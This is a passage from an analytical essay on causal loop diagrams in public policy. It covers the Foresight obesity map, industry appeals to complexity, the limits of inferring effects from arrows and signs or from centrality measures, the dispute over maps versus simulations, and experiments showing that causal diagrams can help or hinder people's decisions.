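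Much else changed between 2005 and 2008, including the prime minister and the departments in charge of obesity, and there is no similar England without Foresight to use as a comparison. The map also came with the forecast, the scenarios and the policy workshop, so even a perfect comparison of strategies before and after October 2007 could measure only the combined effect of all four.

Theis and White's more general findings suggest that the problems were not confined to any one report. Across the period, 29% of policies met none of Theis and White's seven criteria for being ready to implement, and 8% met all seven. Governments often proposed the same policy again, sometimes word for word, without mentioning the earlier attempt. Only one strategy, in 1999, drew on a formal independent evaluation of the previous one. Theis and White think that these problems, together with heavy reliance on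 individual effort, may explain why obesity did not fall. They did not measure what each policy achieved, so this remains a hypothesis. Either way, the map deliberately leaves out existing policies, so officials could not have used it to see what their predecessors had already tried.

### One report, several sets of priorities

The submissions to the *One-Year Review* show what happens when organisations with different interests read a report that ranks few of its own conclusions.

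Two sports bodies, Business in Sport and Leisure and the Central Council of Physical Recreation, saw the need for more physical activity as the key finding. They wanted every department to consider how its policies affected activity, as departments already did for carbon emissions. Their more specific requests included planning rules that would make it easier to install floodlights at sports grounds and tax relief on children's subscriptions to sports clubs. Sport England, which funds grassroots sport, also valued the attention to "calories-out" measures.

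The Food and Drink Federation praised the report for encouraging policy-makers to think beyond "energy in" (what people eat) and for making a compelling case against isolated initiatives. It looked forward to working with government. Tesco, the supermarket chain, used the report to help develop its own health strategy, with better nutritional information, healthier products at accessible prices and encouragement for customers to be active. Neither mentioned regulation. The British Medical Association, by contrast, drew attention to nutrition in early life, pressed for consistent "traffic light" food labels and supported a bill to ban television advertisements for unhealthy food before 9 pm.

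Corporations and Health's *New Report Calls on United Kingdom to Tackle Obesity More Forcefully* (2007), written for public health advocates, highlighted the report's conclusion that "the lead must come from Government". Readers in the food business could leave out this line and still describe other parts of the report accurately.

All these readings have some basis in the atlas. Physical activity and the force of dietary habits are both key variables, and most of the map lies close to a key variable, so almost any organisation could find its own work there and treat it as important. Interested parties read every report selectively, and a ranked list would not have stopped them, but it would have made a sports body that wanted to put floodlights ahead of food advertising explain why the ranking was wrong.

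Weight Watchers, which sells weight-loss courses, shows how the quantitative side of the project worked differently. It commissioned a study with Foresight's simulation to estimate what would happen if more doctors referred patients to its 12-week course. People who finished the course lost an average of 1.5 units of body mass index. If that loss lasted for life, the model put the saving in health care costs at £1,860 a person. The modellers then assumed that half the participants drop out and that a quarter of the rest keep the weight off. The expected saving becomes

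0.5 × 0.25 × £1,860 ≈ £230 per participant,

compared with a price to the National Health Service of £45.

The company had an obvious interest in the answer, and the 25% success rate was an assumption, but a sceptic can see and change it. On these figures, the course pays for itself if about one participant in 41 keeps the weight off for life, even if the other participants save nothing. NHS managers could argue about whether that is realistic and compare the result with the same calculation for another treatment. The map gave the floodlight campaigners and the food manufacturers no such common measure.

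### Complexity as an argument against regulation

More worryingly, the Food and Drink Federation welcomed a report that rejected isolated initiatives. If obesity has a hundred causes, a company can argue that nobody should single out its product.

Petticrew, Katikireddi and colleagues studied this argument in *'Nothing can be done until everything is done'* (2017). They collected public statements in which producers of food, soft drinks, alcohol and gambling products referred to complexity. The producers repeatedly claimed that the causes of a problem are too complex to blame any single product, and that measures such as taxes are too simple to work on such a complex problem.

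In 2015 the head of the Food and Drink Federation wrote to the head of the National Health Service in England that obesity "cannot be reduced to the demonization of one ingredient", meaning sugar. The soft drinks industry used the same reasoning against a tax on its products. When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's over their obesity, the company argued that so many factors affect a person's weight that a court could not attribute the harm to its food. Makers of spirits, wine and beer made similar points to the World Health Organization about its alcohol strategy. Of 37 submissions, 20 mentioned complexity and 25 rejected "one-size-fits-all" solutions.

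The industries themselves usually proposed information, education and personal responsibility, which are no more complex than a tax. Petticrew and colleagues see this as a sign that the appeal to complexity serves mainly to prevent regulation. They use the term "complexity fallacy" for the belief that only complex solutions can address complex problems. Their counterexample is smoking, which has many social, cultural and economic causes. Governments can still identify one, such as marketing, and act on it.

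Petticrew and colleagues searched for statements about complexity, so most of their examples cannot show how common the argument is or how often it succeeds. Britain introduced its levy on sugary drinks despite the argument. Savona, writing with different co-authors, reports in a later study, *'Complexity' as a rhetorical smokescreen for UK public health inaction on diet*, that critics have accused Petticrew and colleagues of cherry-picking.

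Savona, Thompson and colleagues tried to meet that objection with 18 interviews and a close reading of eight documents, including the Foresight report, the 2008 strategy and publications by Tesco, PepsiCo and the Food and Drink Federation. They conclude that both government and industry used complexity as an excuse. The 2008 strategy, for example, compares obesity to climate change and warns that government action alone will not be enough. It names individuals, communities and industry before government. An academic they interviewed saw a danger that "everybody's problem" becomes "nobody's responsibility".

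The order of names in a sentence is weak evidence of a motive, and the same government was spending £372 million. Government also cannot reduce obesity alone. The academic's warning fits better with Theis and White's count, in which most of the 2008 policies did not say who was responsible. Interviewees did not divide neatly between industry and its critics, as one executive at a multinational food company said that public education achieves very little without lasting changes to the environment and support from regulation.

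Both groups of researchers defend the study of complexity. Petticrew and colleagues say that public health problems are complex, and they cite Foresight's work as an attempt to find points for intervention. They object that industry mentions complexity and stops there. Misusing a map does not make its arrows wrong, just as genetics and stress can still affect the heart when a tobacco company cites them. The argument is also older than the atlas. The case against McDonald's dates from 2002, and tobacco companies had long made similar claims about heart disease and cancer. A close reader can even use the atlas against the food industry, because it includes the pressure on companies for growth and profit among the causes of obesity.

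Even so, the atlas team insisted on a concerted effort across the whole system. This comes close to the complexity fallacy, and it does not follow from the map. Even when a map shows many causes, one of them may matter a great deal, and a single tax may do more good than a dozen programmes. A lobbyist who opposed such a tax could accurately quote the team's insistence on a concerted effort. The lobbyist would have had less to use if the team had said instead that the map cannot show whether one measure would be enough.

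### Policy and prevalence in 2025 and 2026

English policy has since moved towards the restrictions that were rare in 2008. Theis and White found more of them in the later strategies, including five among the 33 policies of 2018. The proposals in those years included limits on promotions of unhealthy food and a 9 pm watershed for advertising it. Restrictions on volume promotions such as "buy one, get one free" took effect in England in October 2025. A ban on television advertisements for less healthy food before 9 pm and on paid online advertising for it followed in January 2026. These are single measures that impose a legal duty, and the British Medical Association had supported a ban before 9 pm in the 2007–08 parliamentary session.

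Obesity remains common. When Theis and White published their study in 2021, 67% of men and 60% of women in England were overweight or obese, and nearly three decades of strategies had not reduced prevalence. In 2018 the government set a new target of halving childhood obesity by 2030. Schools still take part in a yearly national survey of children's height and weight at the start and end of primary school, under the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *National Child Measurement Programme* (2014, updated July 2026). *GP warns Childhood Obesity Crisis is Starting before Primary School* (Manga, 2026) reported new figures in November showing that more than one in ten children already have obesity when they start primary school.

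Obesity has risen more slowly than Foresight projected. By 2017, according to Jebb, estimates of obesity in 2030 were almost ten percentage points below the original projections. Jebb thinks it would be foolish to credit the report with that improvement. McPherson and colleagues had extended past trends without modelling their causes, so we cannot tell from the gap between forecast and outcome whether policy slowed the rise or the trend was already changing.

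## What can be inferred from arrows and signs alone

The atlas chose its leverage points largely by counting arrows, and researchers now do much the same with maps of many other problems. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much can be inferred from arrows and signs. A policy-maker needs to know at least whether more of some measure would make the problem better or worse, and even a map with three variables can fail to settle that.

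### When two paths disagree

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require more safety testing of AI systems. A small map of the question has three variables, testing (T), deployment (D) and harm (H), joined by four arrows:

- Testing lowers harm directly, with strength a, because developers find faults before release.
- Testing raises deployment, with strength b, because customers trust tested products and buy more of them.
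- Deployment raises harm, with strength c, because more people use the systems for more purposes.
- Harm lowers deployment, with strength d, because it leads to regulation.

A strength of 0.5 means that a one-unit rise in the first variable moves the second by half a unit. If T, D and H stand for changes from today's levels, the arrows give two equations:

D = bT − dH

H = cD − aT

Substituting the first into the second gives the effect of testing on harm once everything has settled:

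H = T(bc − a) / (1 + cd)

Now let b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and d = 1, and raise testing by one unit.

| Strength of testing's direct effect (a) | Change in harm | Change in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.13 | +0.73 |
| 0.2 | +0.07 | +0.53 |

The numbers are invented, but the arrows and signs are the same in both rows. In the first row, the government should require the tests. In the second, testing still makes each product safer, but the extra deployment more than cancels the benefit, so the government should either drop the requirement or combine it with a limit on deployment. The same map is consistent with opposite advice, depending on whether a is larger or smaller than bc (0.3 here).

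The map's only loop, from deployment to harm and back, is balancing, so it affects the size of the result but not its direction. If regulators react four times as strongly (d = 4), the changes in harm shrink to −0.07 and +0.03. A strong regulator reduces the benefit of testing as well as the damage, because when harm falls, the regulator relaxes and deployment rises.

### Loop gain, delays and thresholds

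Reinforcing loops make the strengths matter even more. The gain of a loop, g, is the product of the strengths around it. A push of one unit comes back as g, then as g², and so on, so the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g), provided g is below 1.

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original effect, 0.9 multiplies it by ten and 0.95 by twenty. Experts could easily disagree over whether a gain is 0.9 or 0.95, and the higher value would double the forecast.

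At a gain of exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before, so the growth is exponential. The formula no longer applies because the system never reaches the resting point it describes. At g = 1.5, for example, it gives −2, which would mean that an upward push ended in a fall. Growth continues until something weakens the loop, such as a shortage of chips or customers. In a race between AI developers, if the gain is 0.5, a modest measure against the race has a modest, lasting effect. If the gain is above 1, a measure that leaves it unchanged can only postpone the growth.

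Delays can make a balancing loop cause swings instead of damping them. Suppose that regulators in the testing example respond to last year's harm, and let a = 0.5. With d = 1, harm changes by −0.20 in the first year, −0.10 in the second and −0.15 in the third, and settles near −0.13. With d = 3, the formula gives −0.08, but the yearly figures are −0.20, +0.10, −0.35 and +0.33, and the swings keep widening because regulators relax too much after a good year and tighten too much after a bad one. Evaluators who measured harm in the second year would then reach the opposite conclusion from those who measured it in the third.

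The strength of an arrow can also change as the variables do. Regulators may ignore harm until there is a scandal, in which case d is close to zero below some threshold and large above it. An arrow's sign can change too. Coyle's *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999) includes a map of hospital care for elderly psychiatric patients in which several arrows carry both signs. A longer stay delays a patient's next relapse up to a point, after which the patient becomes used to the institution and relapses sooner.

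When a system has several loops, the dominant one can change over time. In Richardson's simplified epidemic, a reinforcing loop (contagion) dominates at first, but a balancing loop takes over as the number of people who can still catch the disease falls. *LoopX* (2019) presents software that calculates and animates which loop is dominant at each moment, but the software needs a running simulation. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, writes that understanding complex systems requires mastering concepts such as feedback, stocks and flows, time delays and nonlinearity, and of these an ordinary causal loop map shows only feedback.

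### Where signs do settle the direction

The testing map does show that testing raises deployment, whatever the strengths of the arrows. Customers buy more of a product that has been tested, and testing reduces harm, which leads to less regulation and so more deployment. A signed map can therefore determine some answers while leaving others open, and ecologists have worked out how to tell which ones it determines.

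The ecologist Richard Levins developed loop analysis in the 1970s. *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis* (Justus, 2005) explains his view that a model can maximise at most two of generality, realism and precision. Loop analysis gives up precision. An ecologist usually knows that foxes reduce the number of rabbits, but measuring every interaction among n species means estimating n² numbers, each of which may need many experiments.

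Loop analysis lists every route by which a lasting change in one variable can affect another, including the feedback among variables not on the route. If all the routes have the same sign, the direction of the effect is certain. If they conflict, the analyst can sometimes write down the condition that determines the direction, such as "harm falls if a is greater than bc". In large networks, such a condition may have hundreds of terms, too many for anyone to interpret.

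Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, looked for a way to handle those cases. They count the positive routes (P) and the negative routes (N) and give each prediction a weight:

weight = |P − N| / (P + N)

Testing affects deployment through two positive routes, so the weight of that prediction is 1. It affects harm through one positive route and one negative route, which gives a weight of 0. In a plankton community with five variables, one prediction rests on six positive routes and one negative, so its weight is (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. Of that community's 25 predictions, 8 are certain, 5 are completely ambiguous and 12 fall in between.

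Dambacher and colleagues tested how far to trust the weights by giving the links in 18 networks of five or ten variables random strengths between 0.01 and 1, thousands of times. They kept only the versions that would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. The predicted sign was generally right more than 90% of the time when the weight was above 0.5, which means that more than three routes push in one direction for every one that pushes in the other. Reliability dropped quickly below 0.5.

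This is encouraging for small or sparsely connected maps. But Dambacher and colleagues also calculated the weights for two food webs that other ecologists had studied. In Narragansett Bay, every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10. In an abandoned field, 4 of the 36 predictions had a weight of 0.10 and the other 32 had a weight of zero. In such densely connected systems, signs alone give almost no basis for predicting the direction of a response. Dambacher and colleagues also considered the method's predictions of the size of a response unreliable, because a few weak links were enough to upset them.

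According to *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017), the signs alone determine the direction of every response in a network where each variable can affect every other, provided that all the loops are reinforcing and the system still settles down. A single balancing loop between two or more variables removes this guarantee, though some responses may remain certain. A useful policy map will nearly always contain such a loop, since regulation that responds to harm creates one.

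It is hard to tell from signs alone even whether a system will settle down. Justus reports that the economists Quirk and Ruppert found in 1965 that, if every variable dampens its own changes, signs alone guarantee stability only when no two variables directly reinforce each other and no loop has three or more variables. Justus thinks hardly any ecological community could meet such conditions. A map of AI risk fails to meet them if competition speeds up deployment and deployment increases competition, or if harm leads to public concern, concern to regulation, and regulation to slower deployment, which reduces harm.

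Rough numbers can often show the direction of an effect when signs alone cannot. Giordano and Altafini describe a test for systems in which only a range is known for each strength. They calculate the response at the extreme combinations of values, and if the sign is the same at all of them, it is the same everywhere in between. Suppose that experts on AI can agree only that b and c each lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Then bc is between 0.09 and 0.36, so a ministry could conclude, without precise estimates, that testing reduces harm if a is above 0.36 and increases it if a is below 0.09.

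All these results concern lasting changes. The Australian government's Bioregional Assessments, which use signed maps of ecosystems to study how resource projects affect water, distinguish a sustained "press" on a system from a temporary "pulse". A permanent testing requirement is a press, while a six-month pause in deployment is a pulse. An analysis of where the system eventually settles would not show what happens during those six months.

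### Choosing leverage points by centrality

Few makers of policy maps use loop analysis. Many instead rank the variables by centrality, a measure from network analysis, which sociologists developed to find influential people in social networks. This method needs no data beyond the map and always produces a ranking.

Crielaard and colleagues (2023) found 29 papers that used network analysis to pick leverage points from causal loop diagrams, 22 of them from 2021 or later. They examined two commonly used measures, betweenness and closeness. A variable's betweenness is calculated by taking every pair of other variables and adding up the share of the shortest chains of arrows between them that pass through it. Its closeness is 1 divided by the average length of the shortest chains between it and the other variables, so shorter chains give a higher score. The rationale for both measures is that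 the power of a cause fades along a chain, so variables on short chains should have the most effect.

Crielaard and colleagues first tested whether the measures gave the same results for different maps of the same system. They started from a simplified version of a published map in which people's weight affects what their group regards as a normal weight, and that norm affects how they eat and exercise. They then drew four more versions that a competent modeller could defend. One added intermediate steps, another added both intermediate steps and parameters, a third simplified the map, and a fourth removed redundant variables.

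The rankings shifted from map to map. On the original map, betweenness ranked the group's norm above individual body mass index as a leverage point, but adding intermediate steps reversed the order. This would matter to a health department, because the first ranking supports community-wide campaigns and the second supports helping individuals change their diets. Betweenness has a version that follows the direction of the arrows and one that ignores it, and the two agreed on only two of the five maps. The two versions of closeness agreed on none. Closeness calculated along the arrows was the exception to the shifting rankings. Among the variables common to all five maps, it ranked the same one first on every map except the simplified one, though Crielaard and colleagues suspect that this was a coincidence.

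The researchers themselves drew the five maps used in the test, all of one small system, so the test cannot show how often rankings change in practice. They also identify six conflicts between what the measures assume and what a causal loop map means, and this argument does not depend on the test.

| Assumption behind the measures | What a causal loop map contains |
|---|---|
| Influence runs both ways along a link (in the versions that ignore direction) | Each arrow runs one way |
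| Signs make no difference | Each arrow has a plus or minus sign |
| Influence takes the shortest path | A change spreads along every path and can return to where it began |
| Variables differ only in their position | Variables range from cells to societies and act at different strengths and speeds |
| Variables do not overlap | One variable may be part of another, as a shop's special offers are part of the food environment |
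| Each leverage point works alone | Programmes combine measures that can reinforce or cancel one another |

The shortest-path assumption doesn't suit causal influence, which spreads wherever it can, more like an infection than a courier taking the quickest route to a known destination. In the testing example, the direct path from testing to harm is the shortest, but the longer path through deployment determines the outcome when a is 0.2.

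Ignoring signs is worse still for a policy-maker. A variable may affect two others that the government wants to move in opposite directions, so that changing it either way makes one of them worse. No centrality score can distinguish the two rows of the testing table, because the scores depend only on the map, which is the same for both. The blog post *Stop Using Leverage Points* cites Donella Meadows's warning that people often find the right lever and push it the wrong way. Her example was economic growth, which most governments try to raise but which she thought sometimes needed to slow down.

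Mistakes can also come from the software. Crielaard and colleagues point out that the closeness function in the software package NetworkX uses the arrows coming into a variable, so users who want to use the outgoing arrows have to adapt it. Someone who didn't know this and wanted to find the variables that influence the rest of the system would instead find those influenced by it.

### Screening instead of proof

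People who still use these measures reasonably point out that nobody can take in a map with a hundred variables by eye. In *Enhancing causal loop diagram analysis through network measures*, Strelkovskii, Rovenskaya and Borghi (2024) review 41 papers that applied such measures and argue that the measures reduce mental load and supplement subjective judgement. They acknowledge that current measures can overlook signs and delays, and want researchers to try measures designed for signed networks.

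Strelkovskii and colleagues' own case study shows how much still depends on the choice of measure. They mapped a scheme in Tanzania that paid clinics for performance. Among the variables they list, health workers' motivation has the most links, the size of the incentive payment has the highest betweenness, and the clinic's budget has the highest closeness. A fourth measure, eigenvector centrality, scores a variable higher when it is connected to other well-connected variables. It ranks the number of women and children receiving the services first, which is nearly the outcome the scheme was meant to improve. They recommend using several measures together, but someone still has to decide what to do when the measures rank the variables differently.

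*Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, a paper for the 2026 System Dynamics conference, makes a more modest claim. It proposes finding a small set of candidates with a version of eigenvector centrality and scores for how much each variable influences and depends on others, then checking which feedback loops the candidates belong to. The candidates are hypotheses for later simulation, and the paper does not claim that analysing the map alone can prove that a leverage point exists. Crielaard and colleagues also see some promise in eigenvector centrality, which tracked causal influence in simulations of networks without loops, but they doubt that any such measure can replace a computational model.

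This use is defensible, but the screen may drop an important variable, which may then be left out of the later simulation. The obvious test would be to apply the screen to maps of systems that already have a trusted simulation and check whether the variables with the largest simulated effects make the shortlist.

Studies since 2023 have varied in how cautiously they draw inferences from a map's structure. *‘It's about collaboration’*, a 2025 study of physical activity in Suffolk, cites the warning about false inference and uses centrality only to suggest places to look before a workshop. *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries* (2026) treats high eigenvector values as marking the leverage points in 17 maps. *A systems approach to understanding injury care in LMICs* (2026), on low- and middle-income countries, looks for leverage points by counting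 the loops each factor belongs to. In the example above, safety testing would score zero by this method because it belongs to no loop, even though it is the only variable the government was proposing to change.

Some users also expect network analysis to supply information that the map does not contain. *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus* repeats the argument that network analysis can help "quantify the strength and direction" of connections, then applies it to a map with unweighted arrows. No method of counting those arrows can show how strong the connections are.

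### Maps against simulations

System dynamicists have argued over maps without simulations since the early 1980s, partly about notation. Many diagrams label arrows "S" for "same direction" and "O" for "opposite direction". Richardson objects that these labels misdescribe the arrows that fill or drain a stock. Every complete loop in a system dynamics model contains at least one stock, so almost every loop has a misleading label. Richardson would go back to plus and minus signs and draw boxes around the stocks. Changing the notation is easy, but the maps would still not show how strong each effect is, and adding strengths means building a different kind of model.

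Coyle, who had worked in system dynamics for more than 30 years, argued in 1999 that building a simulation model may be a mistake. Coyle agreed that nobody can reliably infer a complex system's behavior from a diagram, and said that advocates of qualitative work had never claimed otherwise, but questioned whether a simulation full of guesses is any better.

Coyle gives the example of modellers who represent vague influences, such as customer satisfaction, as multipliers on a basic rate, which he says is common. Three multipliers of 0.5 reduce the rate to 0.125 of its normal value. But if only the worst of the three problems matters, the right figure is 0.5, four times as large. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers. If each is 0.5, the result is about 0.001, which on the same assumption is about 500 times too small. Better data on satisfaction would not remove the error, because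 it comes from the form of the equation.

Coyle's main case is a 1977 model of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. In the underlying theory, rulers under pressure built more monuments to protect their prestige, which took labour away from farming, and the resulting hunger led them to build still more. To simulate this, the modellers needed numbers, so they assumed that monuments last 1,000 years and that the elite judged its building record over 75 years. Coyle saw no evidence for the 75-year figure. In the simulation, about three million Maya die within ten years and the population falls to effectively zero, but millions of their descendants still live in Guatemala. Coyle concluded that the diagram of the theory was useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse, and that the modellers should have stopped there instead of simulating it.

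The example also supports the case for simulation. The theory looked adequate as a diagram, and only the simulation showed that this version of it led to extinction. The fault may lie in the invented numbers, as Coyle believed, or in the theory, which gave starving farmers no option of leaving. A modeller could find out by varying the numbers, which is impossible with only a diagram. If everyone died under every plausible set of values, that would be evidence against the theory.

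Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, argued against Coyle that simulation nearly always adds value, even when the data are poor. Their reason was that people can formally test a simulation but can rarely do so with a map. When the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, a simulation can still indicate which information would make one possible. They recommended simulation "whenever the stakes are significant and time and budget permit".

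In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) accepted much of this but doubted that the extra benefit always justifies the effort. Where a model depends on several poorly understood relationships, Coyle thought the risk of misleading people was likely to outweigh any gain. Coyle also noted that both sides relied mostly on personal experience and anecdote. The closest thing to data came from a consultancy, which had told Coyle before the 1999 paper that its quantitative models generally gave more insight than its qualitative ones. But these were the consultants' insights, and the clients may already have known them.

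The testing example illustrates this risk. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a, b and c, and draws each at random between 0 and 1. Testing then reduces harm in 75% of the draws, but this figure comes entirely from the chosen range. Multiplying two fractions gives a smaller fraction, so the route through deployment tends to be weak. If the range is 0 to 2 instead, the figure drops to about 55%. A minister who saw only "75%" could mistake it for moderately good evidence for testing, when it contains no information about AI.

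Homer and Oliva's argument is stronger when a decision depends on the direction or size of an effect, as long as the modellers show how the answer changes with their guesses. The minister could have seen from a small model, with ranges that reflected the uncertainty, that the outcome depends on whether a exceeds bc. Coyle's warning applies most strongly to large models that report a single forecast. It also applies to the arrows themselves, since any mistakes in the map carry over into the simulation. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) argues that the field has done too little to examine its causal assumptions, and that models can mislead people when nobody discusses where those assumptions come from or how much confidence they deserve.

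Some twenty years after the exchange, Homer proposed a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. He suggested grading work by its evidence, with only an "A" firm enough to support decisions. A simulation could earn an "A" if both its structure and its behaviour had strong support. A map could earn at most a "B", because nobody can compare its output with historical records. In return, advocates of simulation would admit that a model without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a good map. The argument has continued, and Clancy and Zaini report significant tensions over whether causal loop diagrams count as system dynamics.

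### What a map can deliver

A map can reveal a pathway that people have overlooked. Coyle's map of psychiatric care included two waiting lists, the formal one at the hospital and an informal one in the minds of family doctors, who knew which of their patients would soon need a bed. The hospital's specialists knew little about the real total. Coyle suggested a committee that would meet every few months to review the lists and adjust how long patients stayed. People did not need to know the strength of any arrow to see that the specialists were missing information.

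A map can also suggest side effects to look for. Someone who thinks of safety testing only as a way to make products safer might never ask how it affects sales. The three-variable map suggests that deployment rises after testing becomes compulsory, which anyone can check. If deployment falls, perhaps because small developers cannot afford the tests, then an arrow is wrong or missing. A map can help in this way only if planners keep its less convenient arrows. *Stop Using Leverage Points* describes a development agency that commissioned elaborate causal loop diagrams, chose leverage points from them, and then cut out straight chains of cause and effect to plan its projects. The plans left out the loops, where many of the side effects would have been.

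Finally, a map can help decide what to measure. In the testing example, the direction of the effect depends on a, b and c. The strength of the regulatory response, d, affects only its size, so a ministry with a small research budget can leave d until later. It could estimate a by comparing incidents per user for tested and untested products, b from sales before and after certification, and c from how incidents rise as more people use the same product. The estimates can be rough. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the effect through deployment is no more than 0.3, the ministry knows the direction of the overall effect, and more precise estimates would not change its decision.

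## Experiments on whether causal diagrams improve decisions

Even when the signs on a map determine the direction of an effect, people still have to read the map correctly and apply it to a decision. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving participants a decision with a known right answer, showing only some of them a causal diagram, and comparing how many in each group answer correctly.

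### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 American adults from an online marketplace for small jobs to advise a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, and watching less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight. A third saw only the question, a third also read a short text about the causes of weight, and a third saw the same causes in a diagram with plus and minus signs.

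Without the extra information, 88.8% chose diet, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than people who said it had not affected their answer.

The wrong answers suggest why people did worse with the diagram. Among those who saw it, 14.5% chose the weekend walk, compared with 9.1% of those who did not, and 4.4% chose to avoid friends, compared with 0.9%. These two increases account for the whole drop in correct answers. Both options correspond to causes on the diagram, though the walk fell short of the recommended amount of exercise and friends affected weight only indirectly. The television option did not clearly match anything on the diagram, and about 1% of people chose it in both groups. Critics say that causal maps make everything look relevant, and something like that seems to have happened here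 with a fairly simple one.

The second experiment had a less familiar topic, how a man with type 2 diabetes could avoid needing insulin. Among people without diabetes, 69.9% answered correctly without a diagram and 86.6% with one. Among people with diabetes, accuracy was 61.5% (8 of 13) without the diagram and 50.0% (5 of 10) with it, but these groups were small. When Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants, they again found that the diagram lowered accuracy on the weight question and raised it on the diabetes question among people without diabetes. The diagram also reduced the share who felt very confident about weight from 82.6% to 69.5%, and raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% for diabetes.

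Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal diagrams can help newcomers to a topic but hinder people who already have experience of it. The evidence for this is uneven. The questions differed in more than familiarity. The right answer about diabetes combined diet and exercise, and a reader could find it by choosing the option that covered the most arrows. In a fourth experiment, causal information reduced accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had experience with retirement plans. On a new question about preventing diabetes, causal information made no reliable difference for people without diabetes. People with diabetes did much worse when given it, but there were only 19 of them.

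The participants could read a diagram. When given one, they got 81.0% of answers right on invented problems about conveyor belts, robots and mind-reading aliens, where they had no prior beliefs. People seem to have difficulty when they have to combine a diagram with what they already think.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to explain their answers to four questions about health and money. Accuracy was 61.6% with no causal information, 53.5% when the information was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. These figures don't measure how often diagrams do harm in general, because the researchers chose two of the four questions knowing that causal information lowered accuracy on them.

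Without causal information, people who drew on their own experience or prior knowledge were more accurate than those who did not, but this advantage disappeared when they had a diagram. The people who did best with a diagram said they had relied only on what it showed. Among people who read the text, those who partly agreed with it did worse, and those who disagreed with it entirely did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people who reject the information can use what they already know, while people who partly agree have to reconcile the information with that knowledge.

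Many participants also considered side effects and whether a person would stick to the plan. One preferred exercise to a healthy diet because three sessions a week seemed easier than a daily effort. Such answers counted as wrong in the experiment, even though civil servants using the British toolkit are meant to consider feasibility. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from different interpretations of the question.

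### How much detail is useful

For the experiments in *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) simplified the obesity atlas into a still-complex diagram of the causes of body weight. For each question, they extracted the relevant path, which contained only the few variables and arrows that bore on that question. Some participants saw the full diagram, some saw only the relevant path, and some saw no diagram. The researchers then did the same for 12 other topics, including income tax, mental health, carbon footprints and voter turnout, with full diagrams of 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows each. In two further experiments, participants saw the full diagram with the relevant path highlighted in orange.

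| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant path | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, path shown alone | 68.3% | 84.1% | 68.1% |
| Twelve topics, path shown alone | 59.0% | 72.5% | 60.4% |
| Body weight, path highlighted | 65.4% | 75.7% | 61.5% |
| Twelve topics, path highlighted | 65.8% | 81.1% | 65.1% |

In all four experiments, people with the full diagram did about as well as people with no diagram. Highlighting worked roughly as well as cutting, although for body weight its advantage over no diagram could have been due to chance. Since the highlighted diagram contained everything the full one did, the main difficulty seems to be finding the relevant parts.

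In another experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh added two variables and their arrows to each of the short paths. The additions did not change the right answer, and some should have helped people rule out a wrong one. But they lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 63.3%, which was not reliably better than accuracy with the full diagram or no diagram.

The averages hide large differences between topics. In *Less is more*, 24% of people answered the carbon footprint question correctly without a diagram, 42% with the full diagram and 59% with only the relevant path. For the question about choosing a college, the figures were 44%, 28% and 50%. A full diagram can help when people know little to begin with, but it did not help reliably enough to raise the average.

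The gains from the short paths are harder to apply to policy. The researchers knew the right answer and cut each diagram to the path that led to it, so the short path worked partly as a hint. A ministry using a map to find out which path matters would not know what to cut.

One question about body weight shows how strong such a hint can be. When people saw no diagram, 96% advised a man to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% advised him to fast-forward through television commercials. When they saw a diagram with only three variables, in which food advertisements affected diet and diet affected weight, 44% advised fast-forwarding. Kleinberg and Marsh do not regard either answer as correct. The diagram changed which cause people wanted to act on, so whoever decides what to leave off a map can change the decision, for better or worse. The experiments did not include a short path that led to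 a wrong answer. Including one would have shown how much of the benefit came from understanding and how much from being steered.

### What people infer about change over time

The questions above are about what to do, and barely about when the effects will arrive. Policy-makers also have to judge how a system will develop. People are bad at this even without a diagram, which could confuse them further.

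In experiments published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere. The concentration of these gases is a stock, so it rises as long as emissions exceed removal, even if emissions are falling. Most of the students believed that the concentration could level off while emissions still exceeded removal.

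People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose companies install a million AI chips a year and retire 200,000. If a new rule halves installations to 500,000, the total number of chips still grows by 300,000 a year. The plus arrows that Richardson criticised therefore encourage an error that highly educated people already tend to make.

*How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of laboratory evidence that people misperceive feedback and underestimate delays, so they overshoot their targets even in fairly simple simulated systems. It also reviews 32 studies from 2010 to 2024 in which people learned by building a model or experimenting with an existing one. Thirteen scored people's understanding by comparing their maps with an expert's, while only eight measured how well people made decisions.

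An earlier review that O'Neill and colleagues quote found that people's understanding of a system and their performance in managing it do not predict each other. Some people improve at a simulation because they have got used to its controls. Others decide well because they understand a few important loops, even though their picture of the whole system is poor. This second finding fits the experiments on short paths, and it gives little support to the idea that decision-makers need to see the whole system at once.

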